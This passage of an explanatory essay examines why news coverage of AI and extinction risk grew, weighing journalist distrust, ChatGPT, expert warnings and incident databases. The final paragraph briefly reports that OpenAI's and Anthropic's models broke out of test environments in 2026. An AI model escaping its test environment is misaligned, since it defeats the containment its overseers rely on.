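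The content analyses provide limited evidence about newsrooms. Harms to society appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential risks between 2022 and 2024, so extinction cannot have taken up much of the coverage. This does not rule out that it displaced some other stories, particularly in 2023, because nobody knows what editors would have printed instead.

If distrust did keep some stories about extinction out of the news, readers may have been somewhat less aware that anyone took that danger seriously. They probably did not become more concerned about present harms as a result.

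### Why the coverage grew

The largest change in AI coverage since the Times dispute is that there is far more of it. Distrust is a poor explanation for this growth, because it began earlier. Zai and colleagues describe a steep and continuous rise from the early 2010s, which may have followed advances in neural networks. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in the Times, which found growing fear of losing control of AI alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare. Fast and Horvitz published it in 2017, three years before Metz contacted Alexander.

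ChatGPT is the most obvious reason for the later surge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and that the resulting rush to build more powerful systems made people worry more about existential risk. The paper presents this as a simpler explanation than the view that talk of extinction created the excitement about AI. The timing fits, and millions of readers could now try the technology themselves. But ChatGPT does not explain why reporters wrote about extinction in particular, rather than only about homework and jobs.

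Warnings from prominent people explain that better. Reporters can quote a famous scientist or chief executive who says a technology might end humanity, and they don't have to judge the argument themselves. But the warnings are hard to separate from ChatGPT, because the rapid progress that impressed the public also alarmed some of the scientists. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, and found that they often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. It is natural to report on AI this way when the people building it are also warning about it.

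Real incidents must also have contributed, but the usual way of counting them cannot show how much. The AI Incident Database collects its cases largely from the news, so an increase in coverage can raise the number of recorded incidents as well as result from it. Its editor Daniel Atherton told TIME that the rising total partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some of what happens. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has the same problem because it also counts media reports. It sorts them into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some have taken a growing share of coverage while others have come and gone or declined.

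In 2026, the news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments came within a few months of Coxon's resignation. Reporters could then write about real incidents, an insider's warning, and products that more than a billion people were using. Rationalists had been telling one another to avoid journalists throughout the preceding years, when extinction was seldom in the news, and nothing suggests that they suddenly changed their minds. Distrust that stayed much the same cannot explain why coverage changed so much, although it may still have affected whom reporters spoke to and what they understood.
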